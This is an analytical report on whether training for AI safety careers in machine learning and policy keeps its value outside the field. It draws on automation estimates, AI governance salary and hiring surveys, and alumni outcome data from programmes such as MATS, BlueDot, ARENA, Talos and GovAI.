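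The 1.5 million figure depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued, and the researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. The figures for beginners are less dramatic. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021. If beginners' jobs normally made up 20% of postings, they would now make up between 18.4% and 19.4%. This decline is real, but it is too small to be the main reason a machine learning graduate can't find work in such an industry.

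### Which machine learning tasks AI can do

Machine learning engineers can lose work to the systems they build, but AI has taken over some of their tasks much faster than others. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents complete, without human help, the tasks its researchers give them. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives two more figures from the same research.

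| Task | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

This result is mixed for a safety trainee. Agents are already good at watching training runs, which ARENA teaches, and worst at writing code to run finished models for users, which ARENA doesn't teach. But they are nearly as bad at building environments for evaluating models, and the course does cover evaluation.

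The ranking may differ at other companies. OpenAI's code for running models has to serve over a billion people, so it is probably much harder to work on than an insurer's. OpenAI's researchers also choose which tasks to give the agents, and they may have chosen differently as the agents improved. OpenAI warns that this could account for some of the agents' progress.

Partial automation could either raise or lower demand for engineers. Suppose a project takes 100 hours of work, 40 spent monitoring training and 60 writing code to run the finished model. If agents took over 79% of the monitoring and 25% of the coding, people would have about 53 hours of work left, 45 of them coding. An engineer who could only monitor training would have very little to do, while one who could write the code would be needed on every project, but for fewer hours.

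Her job then depends on how many projects the company wants. If projects become so cheap that the company starts twice as many, it needs 107 hours of work instead of 100, and AI has slightly increased the demand for engineers. If it starts only 50% more, it needs 80 hours and can manage with a fifth fewer staff. The example leaves out the time people spend checking the agents' work, which can be considerable. Agents often produce work that looks finished but contains mistakes that people have to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

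The best argument that machine learning skills will complement AI is that someone has to find those mistakes and decide what to try next. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes an experiment that gave agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and six days. The papers' original authors reviewed the agents' two attempts and rejected both. The agents proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them because of results from poor or artificial data, and responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of changing course. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the work. Still, noticing that an experiment failed because of bad data is very close to what people practise when they study interpretability.

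OpenAI's staff also think they are still better than the agents at choosing research directions and judging the quality of code and data. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), tasks that are hard to automate could limit progress as they take up more of researchers' time. If so, people who can do those tasks should be in demand.

The argument that agents will replace people rests mainly on how fast the agents are improving. Between March and October 2026, their success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours doubled, from 23% to 46%. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. One OpenAI researcher reported being better than the agents at recognising good ideas but had no confidence that this would last. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three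 months, the median answer was 40% of their team's staff. The question was hypothetical, but the answer suggests that researchers see agents as a substitute for some of their colleagues.

Even if AI raises overall demand for machine learning, beginners are at greater risk of being replaced than experienced engineers, because agents now do many of the junior tasks that used to teach people judgement. A course can make up for some of that lost practice if students check code written by an AI, but a student who only learns to write a standard training program is learning to do what an agent already can.

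Cost may slow this down outside the leading AI companies. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. Over 220 working days, that comes to $528,000, almost three times a $180,000 engineering salary. An ordinary software company is unlikely to spend that much on each engineer, so its staff will probably keep doing some tasks that OpenAI's researchers have stopped doing. But they can't rely on that for long, because using agents for the same work keeps getting cheaper.

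## Policy and strategy training

Policy and strategy training teaches people how governments and companies should govern AI and which actions would reduce its risks. Some of the training is relevant to jobs outside AI safety, because ordinary companies now employ people to govern their own use of AI, often on high salaries. Many people nevertheless assume that it is worth less outside the field than machine learning training, because a software company has an obvious use for an engineer who can test language models, but not for someone who has spent six months studying how to regulate them.

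### What the programmes teach

Talos Network, which trains people for AI policy jobs in Europe, runs an eight-week reading group with guest speakers and a week of meetings in Brussels. It then finds its best fellows six-month paid placements in think tanks, governments and international organisations, according to its *Support Talos AI Policy Placements*. GovAI's fellows attend seminars alongside their supervised research. GovAI also runs a part-time course of reading and workshops for people who are working or studying, which 16 people completed in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Horizon (2026), an American organisation, places fellows in full-time posts in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, so its fellowship is more like a first job than a course.

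The table sorts what trainees learn by who else could use it. The sorting is an inference from what the jobs involve.

| What trainees learn | Where it is useful | Examples of other employers |
|---|---|---|
| Writing short, clear policy papers | Widely | Law firms, consultancies, charities |
| Forecasting and estimating risks | Widely | Insurers, banks |
| AI laws | Fairly widely | Company compliance teams, law firms |
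| How particular institutions work | Government and policy work | Ministries, lobbyists |
| Contacts in one capital | Government and policy work | Think tanks in the same city |
| Arguments about catastrophic AI risk | Mainly AI safety | A few large AI companies |

Trainees can use forecasting methods in fields far from the ones they practise on. For example, Luca Righetti of GovAI estimated how much AI could increase the risk of bioterrorism. He supposed that AI raised the share of science graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helped them plan attacks. The yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic might then rise from 0.15% to 1%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. An insurer estimates flood losses in much the same way, by multiplying the chance of a flood by the damage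 it would do.

GovAI's fellows choose their own research topics, and the choice affects how useful the work is in other fields. One GovAI researcher compared the cost of building and running a large data centre in the United States and the United Arab Emirates, and an energy company or an investor might well want that comparison. A paper on when an AI company should stop training a model would interest far fewer employers. A trainee who expects trouble getting a safety job can choose a topic with wider appeal and still learn to do policy research.

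### Whether policy training transfers less

Policy jobs have restrictions that programming jobs mostly don't. Most American federal posts require citizenship and a willingness to live in Washington or spend a lot of time there, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*. Many are also partisan, and even a past donation can tie a person to one party. Someone associated with the party out of power may have to wait years for a political appointment. A person who trains in Brussels and moves to Washington can still use their writing skills, but their contacts and knowledge of the European Commission lose most of their value, while a programmer's knowledge of Python is equally useful in both cities.

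Policy skill is also harder to check than coding skill. 80,000 Hours points out that even officials may not know whether a policy they helped enact did any good. Employers therefore rely heavily on people they trust and on published work. Relying on published work does little for someone whose best work was a private memo, but it can favour a newcomer who writes well. 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance* argues that one widely read analysis of a specific technical question can establish its author as a credible voice.

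The case for policy training is that many employers value its more general parts. The most relevant evidence comes from outside AI. *Getting Your Foot in the Door* (Linos, Sciepura and Wall, 2025) followed 2,141 finalists for four American public-sector fellowships, some of whom became fellows. In the year after the fellowship, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than the other finalists to have a government job. The gap shrank over time but lasted at least eight years.

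The finalists who missed out did reasonably well, and 57% of them worked in government at some point in the following years. They were 12 percentage points more likely than fellows to work in education or academia, 7 points more likely to work in professional services such as consulting and law, and 6 points more likely to work elsewhere in the private sector. Linos and colleagues found no evidence that fellows and finalists differed in their chances of having a job.

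This is reassuring about the people but is weaker evidence about the training. The finalists who went into consulting hadn't done the fellowship, so their jobs aren't evidence that consultancies value it. The fellows had spent one or two years working in government and were no more likely to be employed afterwards, so the fellowship seems to have changed where people worked but not their chances of having a job. The finalists had also passed a selection process that most people on an open online course never face. The summary of the study doesn't cover pay.

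Writing and analysis skills may also be less valuable than they used to be, because AI is good at both. In a randomized trial that GovAI describes, AI tools raised productivity by 34–140% on most of the legal tasks tested. The trial doesn't show whether law firms then hired fewer juniors, but a trainee whose main skill is summarizing laws well now competes with software that can do it in a minute. Knowing which official will object to a law, and why, is harder to replace, but fewer employers want that knowledge.

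The common view is probably right about knowledge of institutions and contacts, which are much of what the Talos and Horizon programmes provide. It is less convincing for the research and writing that GovAI's fellows do.

### AI governance jobs in ordinary companies

The nearest job market outside AI safety is corporate AI governance. People in these jobs decide how a company may use AI, check systems for legal and security problems, and keep records. The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), describes how one company, Boston Consulting Group, reviews projects. Consultants assess the risks before a project begins. Specialists in engineering, security, data protection and law then examine them in more detail, and senior executives review high-risk projects, which can include any that involve children.

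Estimates of the number of AI governance jobs depend heavily on what counts as one. *AI Ethics and Governance in the Job Market* (Wiese, Subbu Rathinam and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than four million advertisements for AI-related jobs from 2018 to 2023 and found that employers sought over 100,000 people a year with skills in AI ethics or governance, most often in finance and the information sector. Many of these posts were probably for engineers or managers who would do some governance alongside other work. By contrast, Indeed Hiring Lab (2025) found terms such as "responsible AI" in an average of only 0.9% of AI-related job postings across 22 countries.

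The IAPP's survey of more than 670 people in the spring of 2024 helps explain the difference. About 77% said their organisation was working on AI governance, and only 10 of 671 expected to need no more staff for it in the next year. Yet 8% said their organisation was recruiting AI governance professionals. Employers were evidently giving most of the work to people they already had, especially privacy specialists. A trainee could read about a severe shortage of AI governance staff and still find few advertised jobs.

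Newer surveys suggest that the work is growing faster than the teams. ISACA (2026), a professional association for people in IT audit and security, found that 38% of organisations had a formal, comprehensive AI policy, up from 28% a year earlier. But its *State of Privacy 2026* reported that the median privacy team had shrunk from eight people to five. The recruitment firm Barclay Simpson (2026) found that 56% of employers of privacy and AI governance staff thought shortages were hurting performance, even though hiring was subdued. These figures come from different groups of employers, so they don't prove that the same companies are cutting staff and adding AI work.

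The pay is high. Kanthasamy and Jones (2025) surveyed more than 1,600 people in over 60 countries for the IAPP's *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26*.

| Work | Median salary |
|---|---|
| Privacy only | $123,000 |
| AI governance only | $151,800 |
| Privacy and AI governance | $169,700 |
| Legal and compliance jobs in the technology sector | $205,000 |
| Technical AI governance in the technology sector | $221,000 |

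Newcomers are unlikely to earn these salaries, because at least 77% of the respondents held an IAPP certificate and so were mostly established in the profession. People with the IAPP's AI governance certificate earn 26% more than people with no certificate, according to its *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26* (2025). The IAPP sells the certificate, though, and people who already have good jobs may be more likely to get one, often at their employer's expense. Government employees in these fields earn less than company employees, according to Think Digital Partners' *Public sector faces talent challenge as digital governance salaries surge* (2025).

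Lack of experience is the main obstacle to getting a job in AI governance. The search firm Axial Search examined 146 advertisements for these jobs and found a median salary of $158,750, but 85% were for people with at least five years' experience, which leaves about 22 for everyone else. AlgeriaTech's *A Job Category That Didn’t Exist Three Years Ago*, which reports these figures, also gives salaries for some less senior posts. Coordinators of "responsible AI" programmes earn $75,000 to $110,000, and AI risk analysts earn $85,000 to $130,000.

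Training about catastrophic risk is only partial preparation for these jobs. In the IAPP survey, the most common obstacles to AI governance were that people in the organisation didn't understand AI or their legal duties, each mentioned by 49%. Someone who has studied the EU's AI Act and how developers test models could help with both. Respondents also expected companies to need more red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its faults. The Canadian telecoms company TELUS lets any employee join a team that red-teams its AI tools, and someone who has looked for dangerous behaviour in language models would know how to contribute.

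However, a bank that uses AI to assess loan applications wants to know whether the system treats applicants fairly and keeps their data safe. It has little use for an opinion on how likely AI is to escape human control. It also wants someone who can turn a law into a procedure that hundreds of busy employees will follow, a skill few AI safety programmes teach. Companies often add questions about AI to their existing privacy assessments, so a privacy officer already knows most of the procedure and only has to learn the new questions. A policy trainee usually understands the questions about AI but still has to learn the procedure.

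### Work that new laws create

US state laws create a small amount of work that suits AI safety trainees well. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced AI to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act requires safety frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours. It covers large developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds a yearly independent audit from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

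Probably at most about ten companies both train models at this level and earn that much, and most of them will have to comply with all three laws. If each needed 30 extra people to write frameworks, investigate incidents and deal with auditors, that would make 300 jobs. Thirty is a guess, but even 100 per company would make only 1,000 jobs. Audit firms will also need people, and will need more if other states copy Illinois.

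GovAI's researchers have studied how outsiders could check whether a company follows its own safety framework, and they expect much of their risk management work in 2026 to concern compliance with Californian, New York and EU rules. People who finished GovAI's programmes in 2025 went to Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Knowing the arguments about catastrophic risk is an advantage when applying to these employers. But many of the jobs are in AI safety, so they don't add much to the options of someone who has failed to get a job in that field.

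The EU's AI Act affects far more companies. The few firms that develop the most powerful general-purpose models have to assess and reduce serious risks. But Article 50 also requires companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and other parts regulate AI used to choose staff or decide who gets a loan. Companies with such systems must number in the thousands. Most of them need someone to list their AI systems, work out which rules apply and keep the paperwork in order, which is closer to privacy compliance than to AI safety.

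Stricter laws don't necessarily produce many advertised jobs. Indeed found a correlation of only 0.21 between the strength of a country's AI regulation and mentions of responsible AI in its job advertisements, according to TechRadar's *Many companies are only hiring "responsible AI" jobs to boost their image*. Indeed Hiring Lab suggests that companies' concern for their reputation may better explain the differences between countries. With only 22 countries in the sample, the true correlation could be zero or fairly strong. Companies may also comply by giving the work to existing staff, as companies in the IAPP survey did.

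Detailed knowledge of a law can suddenly lose its value. 80,000 Hours warns that federal action could override state rules, which would make a specialist's knowledge of SB 53 obsolete. The ability to read a statute and work out what it requires of a company would still be useful.

### People who know both machine learning and policy

Technical governance is policy work that depends on understanding AI systems or the chips that run them. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of chips above a certain performance level. Within months, Nvidia had a new chip for Chinese customers, with the same underlying design but one specification changed so that it fell just below the limit. Someone who understood both the chips and the purpose of the rule might have foreseen this.

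Lazear's formula adds a worker's skills together, but in technical governance, policy knowledge and machine learning come closer to multiplying, because each is of limited use without the other. Suppose a person's value to an employer is their units of policy knowledge times their units of machine learning. Someone with 10 units of policy knowledge and no machine learning scores 0, while someone with 8 and 2 scores 16. This exaggerates the effect, since plenty of lawyers do useful work on AI without knowing how to train a model. But it explains how a small amount of machine learning can be valuable in an office where few people have any.

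80,000 Hours finds that people in Washington often value technical credentials that their holders consider modest, such as a bachelor's degree in computer science. In many policy jobs, explaining a technical idea clearly to a senator's staff matters more than the ability to do original research. So someone who learns machine learning and then moves into policy has probably not wasted the time, but may have studied it for longer than necessary. After the first few months, another year studying neural networks adds little in a job that is mainly meetings and memos, and would be better spent learning how government works. Research jobs in technical governance are an exception, since they require many of the same skills as technical safety research.

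Some people with technical training do move into policy. The fellows listed in *2026 AI Policy Fellows* (2026), from the AI policy think tank IAPS, include a computer science graduate and a former Foreign Office employee who once built neural networks at NASA. Mason-Williams (2025), in *My Experience as a Talos Fellow*, describes taking the Talos course alongside a doctorate in AI. This is a low-risk way to try policy, because a student who dislikes it has lost some evenings and can carry on with the degree.

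An experienced engineer has more to lose from the move. 80,000 Hours warns that technical governance pays much less than industry and that the gap widens with seniority. The work can also leave programming skills unused, as happened to the German workers who lost most. Pay for technical AI governance is much better in technology companies, but they can fill those jobs with engineers they already employ. An engineer may have good reasons to accept a lower salary for policy work, but those reasons aren't evidence that her machine learning skills have kept their market value.

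### What happens to people who finish policy programmes

| Programme | Result | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Talos | 70% moved into AI policy or safety jobs | 58 of 83, from 2022 to 2025 |
| GovAI | About 60% had a longer-term job in AI governance a year later | No total given |
| Horizon | Over 90% moved into full-time policy or government jobs | Probably fewer than 100 |

The organisations define success differently, so their percentages can't be used to rank them. GovAI counts a technical AI safety job as work in another field, while Talos counts it as a success. Horizon counts any full-time job in policy or government. The Horizon total is an estimate based on its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate*, which says the fellowship has placed more than 80 people since 2022 and is training another 35 in 2026. The GovAI figure is based on small groups. GovAI had 81 fellows in 2025,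 125% more than in 2024, which implies about 36 in 2024.

Talos doesn't say what its other 25 alumni do, though they would be the most useful to hear about. GovAI says that its alumni without longer-term AI governance jobs are mostly in graduate education, temporary jobs or other fields, so few of them seem to be out of work. *Where Do AI Safety Fellows Go?*, an analysis of LinkedIn profiles, found that 12 of 62 Talos fellows and 12 of 118 GovAI fellows did another fellowship afterwards. A second fellowship may lead to a good job, but it also adds months of training.

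All these figures describe people who were admitted, and none has a comparison group. Most people who study AI policy will never appear in an alumni survey. GovAI received 18,000 applications in 2025, about 220 for each fellow, though some people probably applied more than once.

### An engineer and a politics graduate

Suppose an engineer who earns $180,000 and a politics graduate who earns $60,000 in an office job both stop work for six months. The engineer studies machine learning and the graduate studies AI policy, and neither gets an offer from an AI safety organisation. The engineer has lost $90,000 in pay and the graduate has lost $30,000.

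The engineer goes back to her old salary. If she gained as much as LaunchCode's students did from the course alone, she would, like Alice, need almost 27 years to recover the cost. The graduate applies for jobs coordinating a company's responsible AI programme. If he gets one at $75,000, the bottom of the range, he recovers his $30,000 in two years. But he might have got such a job without the training, or might not get one even with it. If the training raises his chance by 20 percentage points, it is worth $3,000 a year on average, and he needs ten years to recover the cost.

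The policy training does better here, although its skills are less widely useful, because the graduate gave up less pay and had more to gain from a better job. The result depends on the assumed 20 points, which nobody has measured. If the true figure is 5 points, the gain is $750 a year and he needs 40 years to recover the pay he gave up. If things go badly, she can probably find another engineering job at a similar salary, but he has no experience of compliance work, and most AI governance job advertisements ask for at least five years of it.

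His best alternative was probably a junior job on a privacy or compliance team. Even at his old salary of $60,000, he would have earned $30,000 in those six months and started building the experience companies want. He could also have studied AI law in the evenings. For a career in corporate AI governance, that job plus evening study looks better than six months of full-time study, so the training makes sense mainly if he has a fair chance of getting a policy job he values more.

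The engineer could spend some of the six months writing about a technical policy question, such as how a regulator could check an AI company's test results, which would give her something to show think tanks and auditors as well as software companies. In its advice on AI governance research, 80,000 Hours suggests limiting unfunded independent work to about a month, or a little longer, unless people in the field are encouraging. So neither she nor the graduate should spend half a year writing papers alone.

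Outside funding would make more difference to the graduate than to the engineer. Horizon's separate Career Accelerator programme offers some professionals financial support for a 3-to-12-month move into AI policy (Horizon, 2026). A hypothetical grant of $20,000 would cut the graduate's loss from $30,000 to $10,000, but the engineer would still lose $70,000.

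## Where people trained for AI safety end up

The earlier figures for lost and recovered pay come from people who trained for other occupations. Data on what people who trained for AI safety do now would be better evidence. Several programmes have looked for their former participants, but mainly to count how many work in AI safety. They have published very little about those who don't, whose training is most likely to have been wasted.

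### BlueDot's 2022 course

One of the more thorough counts comes from BlueDot Impact, which received 450 applications for its 2022 course on AI alignment and offered places to 342 people. It estimated from their application forms that 18 of them were already working on AI safety. By early 2024 it had searched for all 342 on LinkedIn, personal websites and blogs, and had sent the alumni a survey. It concluded that 123 of the 342, or 36%, were working on AI safety more or less full time.

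BlueDot credits the course with only about 20 of the 105 additional people. When they applied, these 20 either planned a different career or had no plan. The other 85 already wanted to work in AI safety, and BlueDot believes the course helped them find jobs sooner and do better work. By BlueDot's estimate, the course changed the direction of about 6% of the people it admitted. Even that may be too high, because ChatGPT came out less than a year after the 20 applied, and some of them might have become interested in AI safety without the course.

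BlueDot reports nothing about the jobs of the remaining 219. Some may never have taken the course, because 342 is the number of offers and BlueDot did not track attendance. If a quarter of the 342 never attended, and none of those entered the field, the 123 would be 48% of the people who did attend. Others may work on AI safety without any sign of it online. The rest presumably kept their old jobs or found new ones outside the field. They may not have lost much, since people can take an online course without quitting their jobs.

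BlueDot could have compared its graduates with the 108 applicants who got no offer, since it had asked them for a CV or LinkedIn profile too and could have searched for them in the same way. If 30% of them had also been working on AI safety by 2024, most of the graduates' apparent success would have been due to the kind of person who applies. Jamie Bernardi, who helped run the course, wrote in 2024 that people take it because they are already interested in the subject, so BlueDot can't know which of their later steps it caused.

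### What MATS knows about its alumni

MATS said in its recruitment post for summer 2026 that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security. It had trained 446 fellows by then, so the other 20% would be about 90 people. MATS doesn't explain in the post how it arrived at the figure. It has also given a figure of 75% for alumni from before 2026.

In an older but more detailed survey from 2024, MATS asked alumni of its first four rounds, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, what they were doing. It got 72 answers, a response rate of 46%. Of those who answered, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and 29% were doing alignment research independently. Together that is 78%, but independent researchers have no employer and may be living on grants or savings, so the share who had been hired was closer to half.

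The people who didn't answer could change the result a great deal. A response rate of 46% implies about 157 alumni, of whom 56 reported working on alignment and about 85 didn't answer. The true share was 36% if none of those 85 worked on alignment and 90% if all of them did. It is probably well inside this range, but alumni with a safety job had more reason to answer a survey from a safety programme.

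About 16 respondents were doing something else. One of them was in capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful rather than safer. MATS later listed three alumni in capabilities work, two of whom had answered too late for the statistics. Two of the three worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a huge amount of text, and one of those two also worked on alignment. The third helped start-ups meant to improve AI safety, a job that someone else might well have classified as safety work.

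MATS later commented that its alumni hold eight safety jobs for every capabilities job. If 80% of alumni work in safety, that ratio implies that about 10% work on capabilities, far more than the 1.4% in the 2024 survey. Either many more alumni have moved into capabilities work since then, or MATS now classifies the jobs differently.

The newest survey is the hardest to use. In the third quarter of 2025, 123 of the 446 alumni (about 28%) answered MATS's questions about their careers. The analysis of their answers has no named author and belongs to the same set as *MATS fellow selection*, which warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond.

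In the text of the analysis, the share working at AI safety organisations is 50–80% or more, depending on the cohort, but in its table the share is 83–100%, or about 95% of the 106 people included. The table also shows about 81% working at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced AI, including all 18 respondents from the latest cohort. It's hard to believe that four-fifths of a safety fellowship's alumni go to a handful of companies. The two shares also add up to far more than 100%, so the categories overlap. Neither figure is safe to quote until MATS explains what the figures mean.

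The survey also asked alumni how MATS had helped them, which matters more to a person who leaves the field.

| How MATS helped | Respondents who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Research or technical skill | 32 |
| Stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| Reference from a mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from staff | 13 |

Skill comes first in the table with 32 mentions, but its lead of two means little. According to the text, however, connections and a stronger résumé dominate the list, and alumni mentioned skill less often. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, which summarises the analysis, repeats this claim. The text may be right in a looser sense, because the résumé, connections and references have 75 mentions combined. Skill is the benefit most likely to be useful to someone who leaves the field.

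### Clay's 647 fellows

Christopher Clay went through 647 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine fellowships for *Where Do AI Safety Fellows Go?* He estimated that about 80% worked in AI safety, mostly at non-profits. He later told a reader that he had no formal definition of working in AI safety and had judged by eye. His figure matches the one from MATS, but this is weak confirmation because a third of his sample came from MATS.

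The sample probably leaves out many people who left the field. Clay could include only those who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and a data scientist at a bank has less reason to mention it than someone applying for safety jobs. The 218 MATS fellows he found are about half of those MATS had trained by the end of 2025. His sample also includes people who were still on a fellowship, which raised the share further if he counted them as working in the field.

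Clay estimates that about 130 of the 647 did not work in AI safety. He also estimates that roughly 4.5%, or about 30 people, were at frontier labs, not counting anyone explicitly on a safety team. If those 30 are among the 130, about 100 people were doing something else. He doesn't break that group down, so they could be software engineers, doctoral students or unemployed.

Overall, 11% of fellows did another fellowship afterwards, as did 20% of alumni of ERA, the fellowship in Cambridge. A commenter found this reasonable, since some people need three months to change career and others need six. However, counting the second fellowship as work in AI safety overstates how many fellows have found lasting jobs.

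All 647 had also been admitted to a competitive programme, and MATS alone rejected more than three times that many applicants for summer 2026.

### ARENA's results on the last day

ARENA got answers from all 29 people who finished its seventh round and all 26 who finished its eighth, so non-response is not a problem. But it asked about their careers on the last day of the course, when few could have had any career outcomes to report.

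| Situation on the last day | Seventh round | Eighth round |
|---|---|---|
| Had a full-time safety job to go to | 0 | 6 |
| Being considered for a safety job | 4 | 6 |
| Applying, or planning to apply | 24 | 13 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

All six people from ARENA's eighth round who had jobs had confirmed offers before the course began, so their jobs aren't evidence for the course, although ARENA describes the round's outcomes as an "exceptional return". Nobody in either round reported getting a full-time offer during the course, but this doesn't reflect badly on the teaching, because five weeks is a short time to find any job. ARENA also counts two people as "counterfactual placements", meaning placements that would not have happened without the course, because employers began considering them while they were there, though neither had an offer yet.

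Most participants became more confident that AI safety was the right field for them. Their average rating rose from 7.4 to 8.7 out of ten in the eighth round, and from 8.3 to 8.7 in the seventh. Only one person in the eighth round did not plan to apply for safety jobs, and that person was going to work on the overlap between AI safety and biosecurity. So far the course seems to have led hardly anyone to give up on the field, though it may help people find out whether the work suits them.

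### An audit of 17 programmes

In 2026 an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety audited 17 training programmes, including MATS, ARENA, BlueDot, Talos and Horizon. The auditor used AI to collect the programmes' published claims, then checked each figure against the original page. None of the programmes had published a comparison group or any follow-up of rejected applicants. Two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results. None had defined success before a round began.

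Some of the highest figures came with the least explanation. LASR Labs, which runs a research programme, said that 90% of its alumni were in AI safety or security, but only in recruitment posts. BlueDot now says that 25% of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months, but it doesn't define such a role or say how many graduates it counted. Its study of the 2022 course was more informative.

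AI Safety Camp was the only one of the 17 programmes that had commissioned an outside assessment and published all of it. The camp runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year and has never had a grant from a major funder. The assessors warned that it attracts people already interested in AI safety. Participants who became much more active in the field afterwards might therefore have done so without the camp. Bernardi saw the same problem at BlueDot, and a larger survey of alumni would not solve it.

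The auditor suspected that MATS's results, too, mostly reflect whom it selects. In the 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that determined might have found another way into the field. That is plausible, but willingness to work unpaid shows how much someone wants to enter the field, not whether they can get a job there.

### Comparing people on either side of the line

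The auditor proposed a better test that uses records the programmes already have. Most programmes score applicants and admit those above a cutoff. Applicants just above the cutoff are much like those just below it, but only the first group gets the training. If people's later success jumps at the cutoff, the programme probably caused the jump. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

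Suppose a programme admits everyone who scores at least 70 out of 100. Eighteen months later, 55% of the people who scored 70 work full time in AI safety, compared with 40% of those who scored 69. If scoring one point higher normally raises a person's chances by one percentage point, the programme accounts for the other 14 percentage points of the difference. LinkedIn usually shows where people work, so nobody has to fill in a survey. The auditor added that programmes would need applicants' consent, or another sound legal basis, to use their scores this way.

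The method works only if luck partly decides who ends up on which side of the cutoff, and there is some evidence that it does. When a senior researcher compared earlier and later ratings of 60 junior safety researchers, the average had hardly changed, but individual ratings had commonly changed by a point or more out of ten. The senior researcher had at first rated one of the two best performers below average.

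Small samples are a bigger problem. With 60 people on each side of the cutoff and about half of them in safety jobs, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups is about 18 percentage points. With ten on each side it is 44 points, which would hide almost any realistic effect. Most programmes are too small to run the test alone, so they would have to combine their records. MATS would be awkward to include because each mentor ranks their own applicants, so there is no single cutoff.

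Someone who had worked with ML4Good, another training programme, objected that the test would miss most of what such programmes achieve, because the best three participants in a group of 15 may do more good than the other 12 combined and were never close to rejection. The auditor replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to have succeeded without the programme. Both points are reasonable, but a person who doubts that they will get in is more like the borderline applicants than the top three, so the test would be a good guide for their decision.

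Ryan Kidd, the chief executive of MATS, agreed that a capable independent evaluation would be better than an internal one, but thought it would be hard to find people who know enough about AI safety to do it. He also said MATS mainly tries to get strong people into the field faster, so it doesn't mind if many of them would have got there eventually. In the 2024 survey, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said one to six months.

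Most of Kidd's objections were to a commenter's separate proposal that MATS choose some of its fellows by lottery. He argued that mentors are volunteers who want the best applicants, and that the world may have too few years left before very powerful AI arrives to waste their time on weaker ones. These are serious objections to a lottery, but the auditor's test would use past admissions decisions without changing future ones. It could also measure speed by comparing how long people on each side of the admissions cutoff took to find their first safety job. ML4Good published its own impact assessment after reading the audit, and said it would try to include a comparison group in its next round.

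### People who trained and were not hired

In a January 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Kidd also said that many people do "some moderate re-skilling" and then can't get hired. He said organisations have money and vacancies but want people who can soon manage others or lead research. This fits what hiring managers told MATS about the shortage of supervisors.

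In a written comment, Kidd suggested that the best option for many rejected applicants is a doctorate in computer science or a job at an ordinary technology company. He admitted that this can be "deeply unsatisfying" for people who expect very powerful AI soon. No programme has reported where its rejected applicants go. Kidd's comment comes closest, but it is advice, and he doesn't say how many people follow it or how they fare.

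First-person accounts can't show how common an experience is, but they can describe it. In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, freelance web designer Emily Marais describes trying to move into the field. She did not study machine learning. Over six months, she rebuilt one safety organisation's website and redesigned part of another's, both without pay, and took a short BlueDot course. She treated her paid work "like a side project" throughout. By June 2026, she had promising leads but no paid safety work.

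If Marais's attempt turns out to be a failure, she will have lost fairly little. She kept her commercial clients, and she can show the websites to anyone who wants to hire a designer. Someone who spends six months alone with textbooks on neural networks may have much less to show.

Others took bigger risks. Of 18 experienced professionals interviewed while trying to enter the field in 2026, at least three had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting a family. Another had built tools for testing AI models at night and on weekends, unpaid. These are individual cases, and they were still looking when interviewed, so we don't know whether they later found safety jobs, returned to their old work or had to accept something worse.

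Accounts from people who have given up are rarer. One is the comment from the former safety researcher who wished they had left sooner. A person who now works happily at a bank has little reason to write about it on an AI safety forum, and one who feels ashamed of failing may not want to. We can't tell which of these reasons for not writing is more common.

### What it would take to measure the residual value

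None of these surveys and datasets records what people earn after they leave AI safety or gives a full account of the jobs they take. Any estimate of what the training is worth to them must therefore be inferred from other occupations, as in the estimate based on LaunchCode's programming students. The auditor's test would not fill this gap as it stands, because its main measure of success is a job in AI safety. On that measure, someone who became a well-paid engineer in another field would count as a failure, just like someone who spent a year out of work.

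A study of residual value would need to record more, for both the people a programme admitted and those it narrowly rejected:

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Pay, occupation and skills before applying | Strong applicants would have earned more anyway |
| Pay and working time given up in order to train | A gain may be smaller than the cost |
| Other courses and fellowships | Rejected applicants often train somewhere else |
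| Every job over about five years, with pay and gaps | The first job may be a stopgap |
| How much each job uses the training | A good salary doesn't prove that the skills are useful |

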